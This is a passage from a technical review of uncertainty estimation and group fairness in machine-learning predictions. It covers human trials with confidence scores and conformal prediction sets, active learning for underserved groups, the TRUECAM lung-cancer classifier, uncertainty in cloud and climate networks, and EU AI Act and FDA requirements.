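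Sargeant and colleagues compare withholding an uncertain prediction with showing it alongside a warning. Withholding creates two procedures, so if group B's predictions are more often uncertain, its members wait longer and depend more on which staff member reviews their case. A warning keeps the same procedure for everyone, but staff may take it as a reason to reject a favourable prediction. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning, mainly on legal grounds, but say it is unclear whether warnings lead to better decisions.

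People may also fail to notice a network's mistakes. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by researchers on their own experiments, reports that nurses did not reliably recognise when an AI's predictions were wrong. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, but put in less effort when the AI was confident. This reduced effort is especially harmful for a group in which the network makes confident mistakes.

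Good uncertainty estimates can help people make more accurate decisions, even if the AI is no more accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) assigned 110 people to five versions of an AI adviser. Four versions were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Among people who used these four, accuracy after advice ranged from 67% to 78% and was higher when the confidence was more informative. The fifth version was right only 55% of the time, yet people who used it also reached 78%. Each version had only 21 to 23 users, so these figures are rough.

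### Prediction sets as an aid to decisions

A prediction set gives a doctor a short list of diagnoses instead of one. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such lists help in a randomised trial. Each of 450 online participants did one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in a comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but only the conformal sets varied in size.

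People given conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people given fixed lists of three answers. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. In a further test, less efficient conformal sets, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, lowered accuracy to 56.9%. People did best when the set contained a single answer.

Other results are less encouraging for referral. On the emotion and name tasks, the model alone was more accurate than the people it assisted. People without help were also less accurate on questions where the model gave larger sets, so the same questions were difficult for both. On photographs of objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets, its sets tended to make people less accurate.

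### Equal coverage or equal set size

A second trial by Cresswell and colleagues examined whether prediction sets help all groups equally. It had 600 participants, 200 per task, who each answered 50 questions. The groups consisted of the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not the participants. Some prediction sets used a single threshold for all groups, while others used a separate threshold for each group to equalise coverage.

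The measure of unfairness was based on odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. For each group, the researchers calculated how much the sets improved the odds compared with no help. They then divided the largest improvement by the smallest, so 1 means that every group benefited equally:

| Task and groups | Gap in set size, one threshold | Gap in set size, separate thresholds | Unequal benefit, one threshold | Unequal benefit, separate thresholds |
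|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by sex | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice, by sex | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Separate thresholds made the benefit less equal in every task. For the photographs, they raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people. The model was less accurate for older people, so equal coverage required larger sets for them, and larger sets help less. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalising set size.

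The evidence for this recommendation is consistent but not strong. Some of the effects, including the 9% drop, were not statistically significant, so the recommendation relies mainly on the three tasks agreeing. As a counterexample, a third version of the sets, which fixed only the average number of answers, had almost no gap in set size for the biographies (0.01), but its benefit was as unequal as with separate thresholds (1.34).

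In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using language models instead of people, at a cost of as little as $1 for 60,000 answers. Separate thresholds were again less fair in all three tasks, although the effect sizes differed greatly from the human results. For voices, one group benefited 79% more than the other with language models, compared with 28% with people. They then added an income-prediction task and compared five ways of building the sets. In all four tasks, benefits tended to be more equal under methods with a smaller gap in set size and less equal under methods with a smaller gap in coverage, though each trend is based on only five methods.

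Equalising set size has a risk that these averages don't show. In the first trial, people chose an answer from the conformal set at about the same rate as the stated coverage. For example, when they were told that 92% of sets contained the right answer, they chose from the set 92% of the time. If a hospital told doctors that its sets had 90% coverage, but coverage for group B was 72%, doctors who relied on the sets 90% of the time would rely on them too much for group B.

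A hospital could keep one threshold and tell doctors the actual coverage for each group, but neither trial tested this or involved doctors. The hospital could also use separate thresholds for the audit and show doctors a different kind of set.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. For example, if a set includes every diagnosis with a probability above 20%, a patient with probabilities of 75% and 21% gets the same two-diagnosis set as one with 49% and 48%, although a doctor might treat the two patients differently.

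### Showing accuracy on similar cases

Hospitals could instead tell doctors how accurate the network is. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment with 272 people and concludes that showing a system's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, while stating its overall accuracy did not. The experiment's original paper supports both findings but also shows that ordinary confidence scores worked about as well as performance on similar cases.

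In that experiment, reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), American adults judged whether 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. A random forest predicted 32 of the 40 correctly. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a single decision tree to predict the forest's mistakes. Each end point of this tree grouped similar people, and the screen showed the forest's accuracy for that group.

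| Help given | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two scores were significantly higher than the score without help, by about one or two right answers out of 40. Anyone who had followed every prediction would have scored 80%.

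The summary by Gurney and colleagues also describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but in the original results, people who saw this information were more likely to accept those wrong answers. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, the odds of accepting a confident wrong answer were about 1.9 times as high with accuracy on similar cases and 2.8 times as high with confidence scores. The difference between these two was not significant. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, both kinds of information reduced the odds of accepting its answer by about 40%.

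Behzad and colleagues chose the 40 cases so that confidence and accuracy on similar cases were both high or both low, so the experiment can't show which is better when they differ, as they might for group B. If network 2 displayed 93% confidence for these patients, doctors would probably accept more of its wrong answers. Accuracy on similar cases would be closer to 75%, but only if the program compared each patient with others from group B.

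### When more data reduces a gap

Collecting data helps if a group's errors come from too few examples. *JUCAL* suggests comparing the average epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty over new cases before spending money. More labelled examples are the better investment if the epistemic part is larger, and more measurements per patient are better if the aleatoric part is larger. This is a reasonable starting point, but the aleatoric part can include ignorance that all versions of a network share, so the hospital should check it against actual errors.

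A simple check is to train the network three times, with a quarter, half and all of group B's existing records. If its accuracy for group B rises from 63% to 69% to 75%, more records will probably help. If it stays at 75% each time, the remaining errors are more likely to come from noise, bad labels or the network's design.

The hospital can then use active learning to choose which cases to label. A program repeatedly selects the cases a model is most uncertain about, and an expert labels them. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) tested this on brain scans in which the researchers had made one group's anatomy harder to outline. Selecting scans by the entropy of the predictions in the relevant region reduced the gap between groups, and giving extra weight to the worse-off group reduced it further. Random selection usually gave the best overall accuracy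 but left a larger gap.

In a version with weak planted bias, training only on the harder group gave the same overall score as training on both groups (0.90, where 1 is a perfect outline) and cut the gap between them from 0.01 to 0.002. Real groups may differ in ways that make training on only one a bad idea, so the result supports collecting more data from the harder group rather than discarding the other group's data.

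A person's group may be unknown before an expert labels their case. *FairBED* (2026) studies this situation with census and student records. Its program predicts each remaining person's group from the labels collected so far and uses these predictions to help choose the next case to label.

Using uncertainty to choose which data to collect can waste money when the outcome is noisy. If a blood test is unreliable in group B, a program that selects patients by total uncertainty will keep selecting patients from that group. Selecting by epistemic uncertainty should avoid this, provided the estimate correctly separates epistemic uncertainty from noise.

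If the labels are bad, adding more data labeled the same way can make the problem harder to see. For example, if doctors overlook a disease in women, training a model on more of their diagnoses will lower its epistemic uncertainty and may raise its measured accuracy, while the women remain undiagnosed. The hospital needs labels from another source before it retrains the model.

The hospital's decisions can also determine which labels it sees. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines settings in which an institution learns the outcome only for people it accepts, as a bank does with loans. Suppose each group has 100 sick patients, and a network flags 90 of them in group A and 50 in group B. If only flagged patients have a biopsy, the records will contain none of the 10 missed cases in group A or the 50 in group B, so retraining on them would not correct these errors. A second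 model can fill in the missing labels, but its errors then distort the comparison between groups. Testing a random sample of unflagged patients in both groups is a better remedy where this is safe and affordable.

The hospital also has to decide how to use the network for group B while it collects data, which may take months. If the network's confidence separates right from wrong answers within the group, the hospital can keep using the most confident predictions. If it doesn't, as with network 2, any single threshold accepts nearly all of the group's predictions or nearly none. The hospital should then compare the network's 75% accuracy with that of doctors working without it on the same patients. It should stop using the network for group B if the doctors do better, but if they do worse, stopping would harm those patients.

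## Use in medicine, science and regulation

Stopping use of a network for one group of patients is a last resort. A hospital would rather have a network that withholds unreliable predictions from the start. TRUECAM, a system that classifies lung cancers, combines several methods from earlier sections to do this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* and test it on stored tissue slides.

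### How TRUECAM works

The main task is to tell two common types of lung cancer apart, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small squares called tiles, classifies each tile and averages the results. TRUECAM adds three parts to an existing network:

1. SNGP, the single-network method that keeps distant inputs apart in the features, helps to identify slides unlike those in the training data.
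2. A filter removes ambiguous tiles. A clustering program sorted the training tiles into three groups by their features. One group came mostly from adenocarcinoma slides, another mostly from squamous slides, and the third from both. The developers discarded the third group, two thirds of all the tiles, and retrained the network on the rest. For a new slide, the filter removes tiles that resemble the discarded ones.
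3. Conformal prediction produces a prediction set. With only two possible diagnoses, a set that contains both amounts to an abstention.

The filter appears to remove the right tiles, since discarding the same number at random made the network less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test with Inception-v3, an older image network, on slides from a public collection called TCGA. The table shows approximate results for 89 test patients with a coverage target of 95%. The middle row follows from the reported accuracies:

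| Version | Wrong diagnoses | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 14 | 0 |
| With SNGP and the tile filter | 9 | 0 |
| Full system | Fewer than 4 | 15 |

The full system made 72% fewer errors than the original network. About half of this reduction came from better classification and half from withholding answers. These figures imply that the network would have misdiagnosed about five of the 15 patients for whom the system withheld an answer, or one in three, compared with one in ten overall. The system therefore tended to abstain on harder cases, but a pathologist would still have to review about ten patients whom the network would have classified correctly.

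With a stricter target of 99% coverage and no tile filter, only 1.9% of the definite answers were wrong, but the system withheld more than half of its answers. The reported gains over Monte Carlo dropout imply that it gave a correct definite answer for only about 37 of the 89 patients. Adding the tile filter did not improve this result. On a second public collection, CPTAC, the 99% version without the filter gave a correct definite answer for only about a fifth of the 316 test patients.

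For CPTAC, Zhang and colleagues calculated the conformal threshold from 100 other patients in that collection. A hospital that wanted the same guarantee would also need its own labelled cases.

The gains were smaller with foundation models, which were more accurate to begin with. Before any abstention, SNGP and the tile filter reduced the error rate by about 10% for a pathology model called UNI and 8% for another called CONCH. Across five collections of other cancers, TRUECAM did better than the original foundation models in 65 of 80 comparisons, with an average error reduction of 7%, compared with 22% for Inception-v3.

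With TITAN, the conformal step made the output worse at the 95% target. The original model was already right more than 95% of the time, so the procedure lowered coverage to 95% by producing some empty sets. A patient with probabilities of 52% and 48% for two diagnoses might then get no diagnosis, even though the more probable one was correct. A hospital can avoid this by setting its target above the network's ordinary accuracy or by always including the most probable diagnosis.

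### Slides that contain no cancer

A network trained to separate two cancers has no correct answer for healthy tissue. Zhang and colleagues tested such a network on 218 slides of normal tissue taken from near tumours. When half of the slides were normal, the coverage of the 95% prediction sets fell to 47.7%. This is close to the expected 47.5%, which is half of 95%, because the sets can be right for 95% of the cancer slides but for none of the normal ones.

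Screening the slides beforehand raised coverage to 93.1%. At that setting, the screen caught 98% of the normal slides but also rejected 13% of the genuine cancer slides. Conformal risk control then enlarged the remaining prediction sets until coverage was close to 95% again. To choose how much to enlarge the sets, the hospital needs calibration data with a realistic share of stray slides, and that share may change.

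The best screening score depended on the network. With Inception-v3, average softmax confidence separated cancer from normal tissue better than SNGP uncertainty did, with ranking scores of 0.960 and 0.910. With CONCH, SNGP uncertainty did better, with a ranking score of 0.993 compared with 0.854 for softmax confidence. A developer who chose the score on one network and reused it on the other would have missed many more normal slides.

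### Results by sex and race

Zhang and colleagues report two measures by patient group, accuracy and the average size of the prediction sets. They compare the best group with the worst:

| Reduction in the gap, compared with the original network | TCGA | CPTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | 38% | 78% |
| Set size, by race | 42% | 27% |
| Set size, by sex | 52% | 73% |

The set-size figures are for a 90% coverage target, and the original network in those rows also includes a conformal step. The developers did not train TRUECAM to treat groups equally, so these improvements are a side effect of better classification.

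The evidence that TRUECAM is fairer is weaker than these percentages suggest. The race groups in TCGA were "white", "others" and "not reported", so part of the gap may involve patients whose race is unknown. The smallest group in CPTAC had 49 patients, so at an accuracy near 85%, its 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Training the network 20 times does not reduce this margin, because the patients stay the same.

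These measures do not include coverage by group. TRUECAM uses one threshold for everyone, so a hospital would need to check coverage in each group before taking equal set sizes as a sign of equal treatment.

### From stored slides to clinics

No pathologist used TRUECAM to make decisions in these tests. Zhang and colleagues say that future studies must examine how pathologists use its outputs, when they override them, and whether patients benefit. The experiments on how people respond to confidence scores and prediction sets give no reason to assume that a system that performs well on stored slides will improve diagnoses.

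Researchers have already used conformal prediction in pathology. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied it to an ensemble that listed the likely diagnoses for a biopsy and flagged cases where confidence was too low.

An uncertain prediction can also lead to a second test instead of a second opinion. *Uncertainty aware AI for tumor subtyping with histology and immunohistochemistry* (Hosseini, Hannetel and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for kidney tumours. A network first classifies an ordinary slide. If its confidence is low, the laboratory stains the tissue for particular proteins (immunohistochemistry). This helps when the first image lacks the necessary information, and it saves the cost of staining every sample. But a confident mistake on the ordinary slide would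 not trigger the second test.

A simple kind of abstention has been in clinical use for years. American regulators authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, in 2018. It screens photographs for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them, and returns no diagnosis if the photographs are too poor. This image-quality check gives the clinician no estimate of how uncertain the diagnosis is when the photographs are good.

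Language models add a further difficulty because they can give a fluent answer to almost any medical question. *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, DeBonis's article about the pharmacist and AI researcher Andrea Sikora, reports that these models do not express uncertainty by default, although some interventions make them better at recognising it.

### Errors in the measurements of a cloud

Medical studies usually treat the recorded image and diagnosis as exact. Atmospheric scientists often can't, because their instruments have large and well-documented errors. In one application, a network predicts how fast cloud droplets collide and merge into drizzle, a process called autoconversion. Its four inputs are the amount of water in cloud droplets, the number of droplets, and the same two quantities for drizzle. Aircraft measured them over the eastern North Atlantic, with uncertainties of 20% to 50%.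 The training labels, calculated from the measured droplet sizes, are uncertain by about 53%.

The researchers separated four sources of uncertainty:

- errors in the new input;
- errors in the training and test data;
- differences between networks with other starting weights and another order of examples;
- the network's own imperfection, estimated from its errors on test data.

The researchers made 20 copies of the training data, each with different random errors added, and trained 20 networks on each copy. They then made 100 altered versions of each new input and ran each version through all 400 networks, which gave 40,000 outputs per case. Finally, they added the errors that the networks made on similar test cases.

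The resulting ranges for the predicted rate often spanned about a factor of ten. The researchers conclude that errors in the training and test data contributed the most, and that the new input and the network's imperfection each added roughly half as much. The order is less clear in their detailed results, where the new input and the imperfection together produced most of the width, while errors in the data mainly made the distributions lopsided or gave them two peaks.

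In both accounts, the starting weights and the order of the examples hardly mattered. Twenty networks that differed only in these two ways gave almost the same answer, so an ordinary ensemble would have missed nearly all of the uncertainty. The same could happen in a hospital if a blood test is unreliable in group B. Five networks trained on the recorded values may agree closely about a patient whose value is wrong. An auditor can check for this by changing the value within the test's known error and running the networks again.

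The researchers also argue that ordinary ensembles are statistically invalid. The networks in an ensemble fit the training data slightly differently, and these differences add up over more than six million training examples. If each network were weighted in proportion to its likelihood, the best one would receive practically all the weight and the next about e^(−824) of it. The researchers' method avoids this by stopping the training of every network at nearly the same loss.

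This is a reasonable objection to treating an ensemble as an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior, but a weaker objection to using ensembles, which have done well in direct tests of calibration and error detection. The calculation also assumes that every example contributes independent evidence, although measurements taken seconds apart inside one cloud are probably related. The researchers justify their wider ranges by how they derived the method, but they did not run a coverage test, which would measure how often the ranges contain the right rate. Adding random errors to measurements that already contain errors could make the ranges too wide, and only a coverage test would show whether it does.

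### Which uncertainty matters for weather and for climate

A weather or climate model divides the atmosphere into grid cells that are too large to represent individual clouds. Developers add formulas for the combined effect of everything smaller than a cell, and increasingly train neural networks for this. Mansfield and Christensen (2026), in *Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty quantification in weather and climate models*, studied the uncertainty of such a network in a toy atmosphere, the Lorenz 1996 system. This system has eight large-scale variables arranged in a circle, each connected to 32 small-scale, fast-changing ones.

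They trained a small variational network on 800 examples to predict the effect of the fast variables from one large-scale variable. The same large-scale value can occur with many arrangements of the fast variables, and this variation is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The epistemic part is the uncertainty in the network's weights. They then replaced the fast variables in the toy model with the network and compared the results with those of the full equations.

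For forecasts a few days ahead, most of the uncertainty was aleatoric, and adding the epistemic part made almost no difference. How long each random disturbance lasted also mattered. When the program drew new noise at every time step, the forecasts were too similar to each other and missed the true path. The average of 100 independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of only 0.1, while an error that stays constant over 100 steps keeps its full size. When the noise persisted for a realistic time, the spread of the forecasts matched their actual error.

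Climate runs of about 14 simulated years gave a different result. The toy atmosphere alternates between patterns with one wave and patterns with two, and Mansfield and Christensen measured the share of time that it spent in the one-wave pattern:

| Uncertainty included | Result for the share of time |
|---|---|
| Aleatoric only | Too narrow, and centred below the true value |
| Epistemic only, with weights fixed within each run | Wide enough, but some runs stayed in one pattern for unrealistically long |
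| Both | Wide enough, with more realistic changes between patterns |

Short-lived noise averages out over 14 years, but a wrong weight keeps pushing the model in the same direction. Mansfield and Christensen also changed the outside force that drives the system, as greenhouse gases do for the real climate. The runs with only aleatoric uncertainty again missed the truth, most clearly when the force was weaker.

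They also reduced the epistemic uncertainty by comparing the model with observations. Of the 50 sets of weights, they kept the six that best matched the true share after about three simulated years. The 14-year predictions from these six centred on the truth. The three years used for selection are probably part of the same runs, so the changed force is a harder test, and the selected weights came closer to the truth there too. When the runs included both kinds of uncertainty, the selected runs matched the truth particularly well under the original force, but selection did not improve the predictions much under the stronger force.

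Mansfield and Christensen tested a toy system and left a full climate model for later work. Some of the epistemic uncertainty they report may come from the variational network's approximation, since a more exact sampling algorithm gave less. Their analysis does not cover biased training data or errors in the network's basic design, either of which could shift every run in the same direction.

### Physical laws as a test for systematic error

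Scientists can sometimes detect such a shift without labelled examples, because the right answers must obey a known law. For instance, when droplets merge into drizzle, the cloud droplets must lose as much water as the drizzle gains. Suppose five networks predict a loss of 1.0 units and a gain of 1.2, and agree to within 1%. Their agreement suggests almost no uncertainty, but the two amounts should be equal, so at least one prediction must be off by 0.1 units or more.

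A conservation law tests only the quantities it connects. If the networks predicted 1.5 units for both the loss and the gain, the water would balance even though both numbers were 50% too high. Developers can also build the law into a network, which may improve its predictions. The balance then holds automatically, so it is no longer evidence that the predictions are right.

Scientists need measurements to detect errors that no law rules out. The cloud researchers show this with an artificial example, fitting a simple formula to 2,000 points from a known curve. The formula could not match the curve at low inputs. Twenty fitted versions gave nearly identical predictions there, all far from the truth. Comparing the predictions with test points from the same region revealed the error.

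The new measurements should come from a different instrument. If the aircraft's probe always counted too few large droplets, the training labels and the test labels would share that error, and the random errors the researchers added to the data would not represent it. An independent measurement of the drizzle, for example by radar, might reveal the error, just as laboratory results revealed the bias in the health-cost score.

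### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and uses such as hiring and policing. Four of its articles bear directly on bias and uncertainty:

| Article | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 10, data | Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them |
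| 13, information for users | Instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups |
| 14, human oversight | The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, and override it |
| 15, accuracy | The system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life |

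None of these articles requires an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. A developer can state one accuracy figure in the instructions, with separate figures for groups where appropriate, and supply a program that returns only a label. An uncertainty estimate could help a hospital meet Article 14, but only if the estimate is accurate.

These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline by its research service, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices. The amendment changed parts of Article 10 but not the text of Articles 13, 14 and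 15.

The duties for medical devices may still change, because the European Commission can limit those in Articles 9 to 15, among others, where a product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

The standards matter because the Act does not say what level of accuracy is "appropriate". A company that follows the official standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development. A later standard could include tests of calibration or of accuracy by group.

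The amendment also expands who may collect the data for such tests. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, which an auditor needs to compare ethnic groups. The original Act allowed developers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to use this information to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, and to developers and users of other AI systems, but doesn't require them to look for bias.

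The organisation may use the data to find and correct bias only if it cannot do so effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, and it must record why. It must protect the data and control access to them, and may not transfer them to other parties or let others see them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the permitted storage period ends.

These conditions could make an audit awkward. An outside auditor might have to send a test program to the hospital and receive only the totals for each group. If the hospital deletes the ethnicity records after correcting a bias, it may have to collect them again to check the next version of the network. The auditor should therefore ask for the number of patients and the margins of error for small groups before the hospital deletes the records, because nobody can calculate them afterwards.

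### What US guidance recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, except many low-risk ones, before companies may sell them. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on devices that use AI. The draft recommends that companies test a device on data that represent the intended patients and examine its performance in groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity.

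FDA guidance, whether draft or final, makes recommendations that do not bind companies, so it cannot by itself require an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. The agency can still ask for more evidence when it reviews a particular device, including evidence about how the device handles uncertain cases.

A hospital in Europe or the United States that wants an uncertainty estimate with every prediction should therefore require one in the purchase contract. It should also ask for the network's raw probabilities and the right to test them on its own patients, because otherwise it could not check whether the estimates hold for group B.
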